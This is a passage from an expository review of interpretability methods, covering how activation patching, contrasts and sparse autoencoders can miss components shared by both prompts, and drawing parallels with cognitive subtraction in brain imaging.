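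Xu tested how much three models depend on these routines when they complete prompts like Nanda's. Xu identified the heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages over a batch of prompts, which removes the content they copy from each prompt. Removing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 82 percentage points, from 90.4%, but raised OLMo 1B's by 6 points and OLMoE-1B-7B's by 26. Removing the induction heads lowered each model's accuracy by at most 3 points. So a general routine can be essential to a task in one model and hinder it in another. Its effect can also vary by task within one model. For OLMoE, previous-token heads were the most important of the groups tested on the three other tasks. These experiments measure how much the models need the heads, so they don't show whether a contrast would have missed them.

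### Components that are inactive in both conditions

A contrast also misses the idle heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues counted, but they aren't infrastructure, because the behaviour does not depend on them. The same is true of backup heads, as long as the heads they stand in for are working.

A behaviour can depend on a component being inactive. Suppose a direction that triggers refusal is inactive on two harmless requests. The model answers both partly because the direction is inactive, but neither contrasting the requests nor ablating the direction would show this. A researcher would have to activate the direction artificially and see whether the model starts to refuse.

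### Whether sparse autoencoders avoid the problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions:

activation ≈ bias + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from ordinary text rather than from two conditions, so its dictionary can include signals that a particular contrast would cancel, such as a signal that the answer is a country. Training penalises the number of dictionary entries, called latents, with non-zero strengths, so only a few of the many thousands are active on each token. A researcher could therefore find a latent for the country signal by listing the latents active on a single prompt.

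Ranking latents by how much they differ between two prompts leaves out any that are equally active on both. When Li and Subramani applied a contrastive method to SAEs in Gemma-2-2B, only latents that differed between the prompts could receive a score, which was between about 10,700 and 31,100 of the 425,984 latents per example. Most of the rest were probably silent on both prompts, because each SAE has only about 100 active latents per token, but the count does not separate these from the latents that were equally active on both.

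A constant signal may have no latent at all. The SAE could represent it with a latent that is active on every token, but that latent would incur the penalty every time. The bias incurs no penalty, so training tends to put the signal there. Component B from the two-component network always outputs 3, so it would add 3 to the bias and not appear in any list of active latents.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) subtract a learned bias from each activation during training before they compute latent strengths, so the latents describe only departures from that bias. They also exclude special tokens, such as the start-of-text token, when they evaluate their SAEs, so an SAE can score well even if it represents the massive activation at the start of the text badly.

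Ablation can also preserve the constant part. When Sun and colleagues removed a latent's direction, they set the activation along it to the value in the bias, not to zero. This removes only the information that varies from token to token.

Signals that are always present but vary in strength do get latents. Researchers call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, so even a dense latent may be inactive most of the time. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, because a latent's strength can't be negative and a signal that varies in both directions needs a latent for each. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) proves that an optimal dictionary needs at most two latents for a signal along a single line. This fits the earlier observation that dense latents are never active on more than half of all tokens.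 A search for latents that are active on most tokens could therefore miss a signal that is present on every token.

Some researchers suspected that dense latents were an artifact of training. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the directions of the dense latents from Gemma's activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, whereas removing the same number of other latents had no such effect. This is good evidence that dense latents reflect signals in the language model itself. The function of these signals is less clear, since the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) had slightly more success with a related kind of dictionary that contains 30 million features, offering plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest, many of which track low-level matters such as commas,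 line breaks and grammar.

McDougall and colleagues show that a strong enough training penalty can eliminate every latent that is active on more than 10% of tokens. Frequent latents are slightly harder to interpret, which is a reason to remove them. But the penalty changes only the SAE's dictionary, and the language model still computes the same signals. The SAE must then spread those signals over rarer latents or fail to reconstruct them, which makes the signals harder to find for anyone looking for infrastructure.

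Finding a shared signal in an SAE does not show that the behaviour needs it. On a task much like Nanda's, Li and Subramani identified 256 latents that recurred across many examples and concluded that they encode the prompt's template. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. The test may understate their importance, because the researchers kept the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which may also contain information about the template.

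The table matches each kind of component to a test that could reveal it.

| Kind of component | Example | What hides it | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-constant output | Massive activation at the first token | Its value is nearly the same on almost any text | Set it to zero; setting it to its average leaves it intact |
| Response to shared context | Signal that the answer should be a name | Both prompts call for the same kind of answer | Use a second prompt that calls for another kind of answer, or ablate the component |
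| Scaling or gating | Direction that lowers confidence through normalisation | Its strength is the same on both prompts | Ablate it and measure confidence as well as accuracy |
| Copying routine | Previous-token or induction head | The copied content is the same on both prompts | Change the copied word, or ablate the head at the position where it copies |
| Constant part of an SAE | Learned bias | No latent represents it | Ablate the model's own activation instead of the latents |
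| Inactive component (not infrastructure) | Idle head or silent latent | Its output is zero or close to it on both prompts | Activate it artificially to see whether the behaviour depends on its silence |

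## Choosing the comparison prompt, and the case for leaving shared machinery out

A component that responds to shared context no longer cancels out if the second prompt changes that context. The choice of second prompt therefore determines which components patching can find. Many researchers consider this the method's main strength because it lets them leave out components they are not studying.

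### What the second prompt keeps the same

In Heimersheim and Nanda's terminology, the clean prompt is the one that shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is the altered one. Their Merkel and Biden prompts differ only in the person named, so patching between them misses whatever makes the model answer with a country.

Another of their pairs keeps the subject and changes the question. One prompt calls for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country. The landmark is the same in both, so components that only recognise it cancel out. Patching finds the components that determine which fact about it the model recalls, and these may well include whatever makes the model answer with a country. A researcher interested in both kinds of component has to run both kinds of comparison.

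Heimersheim and Nanda also list ways to corrupt the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", whose correct completion is "Mary". The table lists each version by its three names, in the order they appear.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Answer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Alice, John | Alice | The recipient's name | The giver's name; the recipient comes second |
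| Alice, Mary, Alice | Mary | The giver's name | The answer; the recipient comes second |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | Both names | The recipient comes second |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Who receives the milk, and whether that person comes first or second | The first sentence |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Who receives the milk | The same two names; the recipient comes second |
| John, Mary, Alice | No single answer | Whether a name repeats | The first sentence |
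| Alice, Mary, John | No single answer | Whether a name repeats | The second and third names |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | No single answer | All the names, and whether one repeats | Everything except the names |

If a component records that the recipient came second, it cancels when the corrupted prompt is "Mary, John, Mary" but varies when the corrupted prompt is "John, Mary, Mary". Running both comparisons can therefore separate components that track a name's position from those that track the name itself.

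A component that signals only that some name has occurred twice cancels in the first five comparisons and appears in the last three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the final version, with three new names, for finding and confirming "all relevant components". Although this version changes the prompt the most, the next word should still be a name, so components that restrict the answer to names cancel here too.

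Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of corruption matters. They used 500 sentences of this type in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified the heads involved. One corruption replaced the second "John" with "Mary". The other added random noise to that word's embedding, which destroys the repetition. They measured each head's effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected the same number of heads with both corruptions in four of five classes. The fifth class was a pair of heads that detect repeated names, and they detected one of these with the noise and neither with the swap.

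This would be expected if a signal for repetition cancels in the swap, but a single head is weak evidence, and neither corruption revealed such a head with another way of scoring the output. Zhang and Nanda nevertheless prefer the swap because they suspect that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally enter. Under noise, for example, one head that helps with the task appeared to hurt it. The choice also affected their results on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the effect of MLP blocks around layer 16, two to five times higher than with swapped subjects.

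Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to make narrow changes when exploring and wide ones when confirming a circuit. To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher keeps its activations clean, replaces all others with activations from varied corrupted prompts, and checks whether the behaviour survives. This test can expose a missing component only if the component's replacement activation differs from its original one. If every prompt follows the same template, a component that responds to the template has the same activation after replacement, so it continues to support the circuit from outside. A circuit can therefore pass the test even if it can't do the task alone.

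### Two directions of patching

A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss even a component that differs between the prompts. In denoising, the researcher copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. In noising, the researcher copies them the other way and checks whether the behaviour breaks.

Heimersheim and Nanda call a circuit an AND circuit if the behaviour needs both of two components, and an OR circuit if either one is enough. Noising one component at a time finds both parts of an AND circuit but neither part of an OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse.

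Their example of an AND circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, noising finds the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, which can restore the behaviour by itself because its clean activation already reflects the clean values of everything before it.

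According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), most methods for finding circuits use noising and so tend to miss parts of OR circuits. When a method tests connections one after another, removing the first input of an OR circuit changes nothing, so the method discards that input. Removing the second input then breaks the behaviour, so the method keeps it. Which input it keeps depends on the order of testing, which helps explain why repeated searches can return different circuits.

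Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising on GPT-2 Small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did, because either method detects contributions that simply add up. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. As the labels predict, removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, removing one OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function, as one would expect if they back each other up.

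Removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the model more than removing a circuit of equal size found with noising alone. But the combined circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour any better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

Philosophers know the OR problem as overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks because they contain a lot of redundancy, but notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. More often, components' contributions add up, so removing any one of them has a detectable effect. Backup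 heads also usually compensate only partly for a removed component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up about 70% of a lost contribution, so 30% of the effect remained.

Combining the two directions still misses a component that has the same activation on both prompts. Suppose the corrupted prompt keeps "Nobel" and replaces only "Peace". The attention head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so neither direction finds it, even though the model cannot produce "Prize" without it. The two directions recover a complete AND circuit only if all its inputs differ between the prompts.

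To avoid this restriction, Mueller also recommends ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is inactive. Neither intervention needs a second prompt to supply a different value. Ablation would detect the head that copies "Nobel", and injection could reveal a component whose inactivity on both prompts matters.

### The argument for controlling shared components

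Nanda describes a language model as a very large number of circuits, many of which run at once on any input. On the John and Mary sentence, some recognise English text, assemble names from several tokens or register that a second clause has begun. Another reflects how common words are, which makes "John" two to three times as likely as "Mary" before the model has read anything. Most of these circuits do the same thing whichever name is correct. A researcher who ablates components one by one will find all of these along with the few that pick out the recipient. Comparing two well-matched prompts filters out the shared circuits all at once, without her having to understand them first.

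Ablation results are also harder to interpret. If zeroing a component stops the model from answering "Rome" to the Colosseum prompt, the component may have handled the landmark, the English language or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations for this reason, and because activations from a real prompt tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation. In deception research, for example, ablating a component that lets a model write English would stop it from lying in English, but it would be misleading to call that component a mechanism of deception.

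Work in the philosophy of explanation supports this view. Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton argued that a why-question typically contains a contrast, even when the speaker leaves it out. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. Lipton called the alternative the foil. A good answer cites a difference between the fact and the foil and can ignore what they share. A corrupted prompt supplies a foil. If the question is why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John", the components that make it answer with a name at all do not belong in the explanation.

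J. L. Mackie made a similar point about causes in "Causes and Conditions" (1965). Suppose a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now when he did not before, but it cannot explain why he has it when other exposed men do not. Mackie called the range of cases under comparison the causal field and treated what is constant across it as background. When an investigator blames a house fire on a short circuit, oxygen is part of the background because, although the fire needed it, it was also present on all the days when nothing burned.

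Some researchers exclude shared components on purpose. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, wanted to know which circuits in a small Qwen model distinguish useful training examples from less useful ones. They scored examples from a set of science questions on three measures: how reliably the model learns an example, how large its early error is, and how much learning the example helps the model on other questions. For each measure, they compared the top 15% with the bottom 15%. They write that this design plays down components shared by all inputs, such as those for general reading comprehension and answer formatting. This suits their purpose, because a component that behaves the same on every example cannot help rank the examples.

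In practice, much of the shared machinery stayed in the circuits. Lee and colleagues found the circuits for the top and bottom groups separately, comparing each example with a noisy copy of itself, and all six circuits shared a backbone in the earliest and latest layers. They subtracted one group from the other only when scoring examples, by measuring how much more strongly each example activated the top group's circuit than the bottom group's. They then trained the model on the 30% of examples with the highest scores. The table compares its accuracy with the results of selecting examples by one circuit alone.

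| Measure | Top circuit alone | Bottom circuit alone | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of learning | 85.8% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| Early error | 86.7% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Benefit for other questions | 86.6% | 86.4% | 87.7% |

Lee and colleagues say the contrastive score consistently did better, but it did worse than either circuit alone on early error. Subtraction sometimes removes clutter, but here it may also have removed something useful.

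Lee and colleagues' ablation experiment doesn't separate the effect of the circuits' shared backbone from that of the connections specific to each measure. They disabled the 250 highest-ranked of the model's 84,715 connections, and the model's ranking of the examples lost almost all correlation with the original one. Disabling 250 random connections left a correlation of about 0.9 or more. They conclude that the circuits are causally responsible for the usefulness scores. But damage to the shared backbone could disrupt the scores by harming the model's general ability to answer questions.

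### Where the defence stops

Comparing prompts can support the claim that certain components make the difference between "Mary" and "John", but not that the model needs only those components to say "Mary". This is hardly in dispute, and Nanda advises researchers to keep track of any parts of the circuit they care about that they have "accidentally controlled for". The problem arises when someone describes the components that distinguish two conditions as the mechanism of a behaviour.

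In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out which claims different kinds of evidence allow. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses requests, a researcher may say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. They also argue that the available variation limits what a researcher can identify. For example, if tone and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts alone can separate a model's representation of one from its representation of the other.

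Whether to treat a constant condition as background depends on the goal. A fire investigator can ignore oxygen, but some archives lower their oxygen levels to prevent fires. Similarly, someone who wants to predict when a model's behaviour will break down, or to make it break down, has a reason to care about components that every prompt shares. Removing such a component may also damage unrelated behaviours, but researchers can measure how specific its effect is.

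The defence also works best when the researcher knows what she has held constant. She can list this for the John and Mary prompts, but not for a thousand honest and a thousand deceptive transcripts, because the two sets share countless properties that nobody chose. She therefore doesn't know everything that the comparison excludes.

Shared components create a further difficulty when they interact with the ones under study. In the two-component network, where the output is g × s, patching A changes the output by 6 because B has the value 3. If B had the value 1 on both prompts, the same patch would change the output by 2. Controlling for B removes it from the list of results, but the size of A's effect still depends on B's value.

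### The same dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued about this problem in the 1990s. In cognitive subtraction, a researcher scans people during two tasks that differ in one mental process and subtracts one pattern of brain activity from the other. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that the tasks should have similar inputs, such as pictures, and similar outputs, such as a button press, so that the difference in activity reflects the processing in between.

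In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) attacked what they called pure insertion, the assumption behind many such studies that adding a process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. They tested it with a factorial design, which let them vary two processes independently, recognising an object and retrieving its name.

Made-up numbers show what the design can reveal. Suppose a brain region has the following activity:

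| | No name retrieval | Name retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| No object recognition | 0 | 0 |
| Object recognition | 2 | 5 |

Without an object, name retrieval adds 0 − 0 = 0, so someone who subtracted only within the top row would conclude that the region has nothing to do with names. With an object, name retrieval adds 5 − 2 = 3. The interaction is the difference between these two differences, 3 − 0 = 3, and under pure insertion it would be zero. Friston and colleagues found such an interaction in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the region, but it strongly changed the region's response to objects. They concluded that the region takes part in retrieving names when people name objects.

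Their criticism concerns interactions, whereas the blind spot in prompt comparisons comes from cancellation. Both problems appear in the two-component network. Switching between the prompts changes the output by 6 when B is 3 and by 0 when B is 0. The interaction is therefore 6, which reveals B even though comparing the original two prompts gives B a score of zero. A researcher could use a factorial design on a language model by crossing two people with two questions, such as which country each person led and in which city each was born. Components that handle the question would then vary, and she could check whether they change the effect of swapping the person. She would still miss components that behave the same in all four prompts.

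Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, added conjunction analysis, which tests directly for activity common to several comparisons. In a factorial design, it can be combined with a test for interactions. But each comparison still needs a baseline, so a process that is equally active in the tasks and their baselines cancels out here too.

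Sometimes the process that both conditions share is the informative one. *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* discusses the go/no-go task, in which people press a button at some signals and hold back at others. Researchers often subtract the "go" trials from the "no-go" trials to isolate inhibition. But in one imaging study, people's efficiency at gathering evidence for a decision correlated at 0.73 between the two kinds of trial, which suggests that a single ability largely determined performance on both. In a separate large sample, scores based on subtraction barely correlated across tasks and did not predict how people rated their own self-control. A measure of efficiency across all the tasks did correlate with self-regulation, though only at 0.18.

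The choice of comparison matters to surgeons who use brain scans to plan operations near language areas. Voets, Ashtari and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping*, stress that the control task strongly affects which side of the brain appears dominant for language. Both sides process sound, so a listening task identifies the dominant side poorly unless the comparison accounts for that processing. Subtracting the shared activity makes the dominant side easier to identify, as defenders of subtraction argue. However, Voets and colleagues also warn that an active area on the non-dominant side may still be indispensable to language, so identifying the dominant side correctly does not show that the other side is safe to cut.

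Some neuroscientists still defend subtraction. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* reports on JB, a patient with selective brain damage and a short-term memory deficit, and concludes that subtraction works at least for short-term memory of speech sounds. It adds that this conclusion would have been hard to reach by studying only healthy people. The evidence came from combining scans with a lesion, which is the closest thing in a human brain to an ablation.

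## Ablation tests of what contrasts select and what tasks share

Neuroscientists cannot choose where a patient's brain damage falls, but researchers can ablate any component of a language model. They can ablate the components that a contrast selects and check whether this does more damage than ablating low-ranked components. They can also look for components that many tasks depend on and ask whether a contrast would have found them. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, but did not design them to measure what contrasts miss.

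### Contrast localizers

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. To find the brain regions that support it, neuroscientists use a procedure called a contrast localizer, in which volunteers read two kinds of story while being scanned. In a false-belief story, a character might think her keys are still in the bowl where she left them, although someone has moved them. In a false-photograph story, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. Both require the reader to keep track of outdated information, but only the false-belief story involves someone's mind. Regions that respond more strongly to false-belief stories count as theory-of-mind regions.

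Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied it to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used ten stories of each kind. For mathematics, they contrasted 100 additions and subtractions of numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 that used numbers between 1 and 20. They recorded the output of every transformer block, averaged each unit's activation over the tokens of a prompt, and gave each unit a t-value:

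t = (mean on target prompts − mean on control prompts) / standard error of the difference

They then set 1% of a model's units to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. They did this separately for the units with the highest t-values, the units with the lowest, and 15 random selections. Of the six benchmarks, three tested theory of mind, one (MATH) tested mathematics in text, and two tested the vision-language models on questions about images.

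If the localizer works, the units with the highest t-values should matter most. But ablating them did not hurt accuracy significantly more than ablating the control units on any of the six benchmarks. MATH was the only benchmark where ablating the units with the lowest t-values hurt significantly more than ablating either the selected units or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues chart the accuracy losses without giving numerical values. They also found that the units selected with arithmetic mattered more than the units selected with stories on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks.

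The MATH result is not clear evidence of the blind spot, because the lowest-ranked units can differ between the two conditions as much as the selected ones do, only in the opposite direction. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least activated by the task, but the ranking uses t-values, which have a sign. A unit that responds far more to hard sums might have a t-value of 9, a condition-invariant unit has a t-value near 0, and a unit that responds far more to easy sums might have a t-value of −9. The last of these ranks lowest, while the condition-invariant unit is somewhere in the middle. It isn't surprising that a model needs some of the lowest-ranked units for mathematics, since a unit that is more active on easy sums may still help with calculation.

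The random units are a better guide to what the contrast misses because most of them come from the middle of the ranking. If ablating the selected units does no more damage than ablating random ones, the contrast hasn't found especially important units. But a comparison across 11 models, or 5 for the image benchmarks, could easily miss a moderate difference, and units from the middle of the ranking may still vary somewhat between the conditions.

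The choice of prompts may explain part of the result. Hard and easy sums both require the model to read two numbers and add or subtract them, so units that do this equally in both conditions cancel out. The contrast then selects units that respond to larger numbers or greater difficulty. MATH, which includes algebra and geometry, may depend heavily on the units that cancelled out. That would be a case of the blind spot, but the experiment does not test it. Jamaa and colleagues recommend more varied prompts, such as logic puzzles and memory tasks.

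Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, built a much larger localizer for theory of mind. It covers false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral responsibility, and GPT-5 wrote 100 new items for each condition. They measured activations at the last token before the answer, whereas Jamaa and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt. Tsvilodub and colleagues report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, which an earlier study with very few stories had largely failed to find. They also report evidence that models use the same units to interpret language in context, which they call "suggestive" overall.

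The smaller localizer's failure may be due more to its use of only ten stories than to a general weakness of contrasts. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that contrasts have also selected units that matter in syntax. But if every story and every control requires the model to follow a narrative, the activity of the units that do this will cancel out, however many stories there are.

### Heads that represent a concept and heads that change the answer

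A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", for instance, it answers "dirty". In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the attention heads that produce such answers also represent the relation, here "antonym", in the same way regardless of the prompt's format. They used seven relations, including antonyms, translations and past tenses, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

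The researchers ranked the attention heads of four models in two ways. The first was activation patching. They gave each model corrupted prompts, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", in which the examples no longer show a relation. For each head in turn, they replaced its output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

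The second ranking used representational similarity analysis, another method from neuroscience. The researchers compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050. A head scored high if its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, regardless of format. An ideal head would output the same vector for antonym prompts in English, in French and in multiple-choice format.

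The table gives the number of heads that appear near the top of both rankings.

| Model | In both top 5s | In both top 20s | In both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The best heads in one ranking are almost never the best in the other, but the rankings overlap more than chance would predict. Their top 100s share 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share about 10.

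Patching may be unable to detect the heads that represent the relation, or the model may make little use of them. Simple cancellation is an unlikely explanation because these concept heads vary with the relation, although they stay the same when the format changes. The corrupted prompt destroys the relation, so a concept head's output should differ between the two prompts, unlike that of component B in the two-component network, and patching could use that difference.

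Several results suggest that the model makes little use of concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues repeated the patching in Llama 3.1 70B with the intact prompt in one format and the corrupted prompt in another. In each of the six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original top five from patching, but none of the top five concept heads. Two of the combinations are weak tests, because even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers also summed the outputs of the best concept heads to make a steering vector, which had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

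Steering with the concept vector did work when the prompt mixed two relations. In one test, examples of antonyms alternated with French translations, and the last word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave the antonym, "sweet", a probability of 2%. The concept vector raised that probability by 49 percentage points when extracted from English prompts, 54 from French prompts and 35 from multiple-choice questions. A vector from the heads that patching had selected raised it by 56 points when extracted from English prompts. However, the vector extracted from French prompts favoured French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

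Later layers can therefore use the concept heads' output. But the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 in this model, so the result doesn't show that the model relies on them at their normal strength.

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) had already concluded from a similar mismatch in the Llama models that patching is not effective at finding concept heads. They also concluded that the information in these heads plays only a small role in predicting the next word. These conclusions are in tension, because if the role is small, a low patching score is correct and patching has missed nothing important to the behaviour. The researchers also found that concept heads can represent the right relation even when the model gives a wrong answer, which fits either conclusion. On a later conference poster, Opiełka and colleagues ask whether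 models develop abstract representations "but don't rely on them".

The steering results also fit an AND circuit, in which the concept heads strengthen a relation but need other heads to start the task. The patching experiment denoised one head at a time, which misses components that only have an effect in combination with others. Researchers could test for an AND circuit by noising instead of denoising, or by ablating the concept heads, but Opiełka and colleagues did neither.

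They suggest that concept heads may detect the relation while other heads carry it out, or that concept heads may belong to a backup circuit. Ablation could help distinguish these hypotheses. If the concept heads detect the relation, ablating them alone should make the answers worse. If they are a backup, ablating them should do little harm unless the heads they stand in for are also ablated. If the model does not use them at all, ablating them should make no difference, whether or not those other heads are also ablated.

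### Circuits that recur across tasks

Li and Subramani tested whether the components that a contrast selects for one task matter more for that task than for others. They extracted circuits from five models of up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, a version of the John and Mary task, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompt pairs per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest contrastive scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the pairs. They then set the circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts.

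They measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur from one example of the task to the next. They measured this as the average share of an example's selected components that belong to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does:

specificity gap = accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated − average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is ablated

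The table gives the results for the two contrastive methods that they used to score components, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

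Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

The 0.7-point gap is small because different tasks have largely the same circuit. On average, two tasks' EAP-IG circuits shared 56% of their combined components. The circuits are still important, since ablating them removed an extra 56% of the models' original accuracy on average, compared with ablating a random set of the same size.

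Part of this overlap follows from the size of the components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so the top 10% contains about 24 of them. Nearly all of these were MLP blocks, of which the model has 26. Almost any task's circuit in this model therefore contains most of the MLP blocks, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for the John and Mary task are identical. Two tasks could still use different neurons inside the same block. The specificity of the neuron circuits suggests that they often do, although ablating the neuron circuit for the John and Mary task left the model's accuracy on it unchanged.

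The low consistency of the neuron circuits is harder to interpret, because circuits with different parts may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a copying task in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must answer "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models. The circuits differed between bands, and even between repeated searches within one band. But connections found for only one band also helped with the others. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.

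Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The same tests distinguished the two rules, so the tests can detect real differences. Low overlap on its own is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Some of the variation between neuron circuits may come from choosing arbitrarily among interchangeable neurons. The evidence that these circuits are specific is stronger because it comes from ablation.

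In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head is an attention sink. The second places about 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt and focuses on whatever the task is about, with 34% going to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the John and Mary task. The third divides its attention between the start of the text and the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks do general work, such as storing facts or turning tokens into a more useful form, but leave analyzing these blocks to future work.

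They also split pairs of circuits into the part both tasks share and the parts unique to each. For this test, they kept only components selected for every example. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. The components unique to the addition circuit were much more specific, and ablating them removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

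Li and Subramani call the MLP blocks "shared infrastructure" because many tasks use them, but that doesn't make them condition-invariant. Both scoring methods multiply by the difference in activation between two paired prompts, so the activations of all 17 components must differ within pairs. An MLP block may do the same job in all six tasks, but it will write different vectors for "47 + 63" and "21 + 35". A component like B in the two-component network would appear in none of the circuits, even if every task depended on it.

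Each pair of science prompts contains the same question with the answer options in a different order. Everything before the first changed option therefore cancels, including the model's processing of the question. The resulting circuit may have more to do with finding the position of the right option than with science.

A side experiment by Li and Subramani comes closer to testing components outside the circuits. They followed OLMo-2-1B, which has 272 heads and MLP blocks, through its training. In its final stage, the model was nearly always right about the colours of objects. When they built circuits from the top 10% of components, ablating a random set of components from outside the circuit harmed this task as much as ablating the circuit. So components that a contrast leaves out can be as important as the ones it selects. But the result doesn't show that the omitted components were condition-invariant.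 Some of them may have differed between the prompts by just too little to reach the top 10%, and a model this small may break down after losing almost any group of components.

### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched, without a contrast, for neurons that a model uses all the time. They gave each model four prompts, which were a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. They also counted channels in the attention layers as neurons, which gives Llama-3.1-8B a total of 1,245,184 neurons.

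For each prompt, they averaged the size of every neuron's activation over the tokens the model generated. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their part of the network on all four prompts. They then set more and more of these neurons to zero, starting with the most active, until the model collapsed. They call the resulting set keystone neurons. The search resembles the conjunction analysis that Price and colleagues introduced in brain imaging, but it subtracts no baseline, so no activity cancels out.

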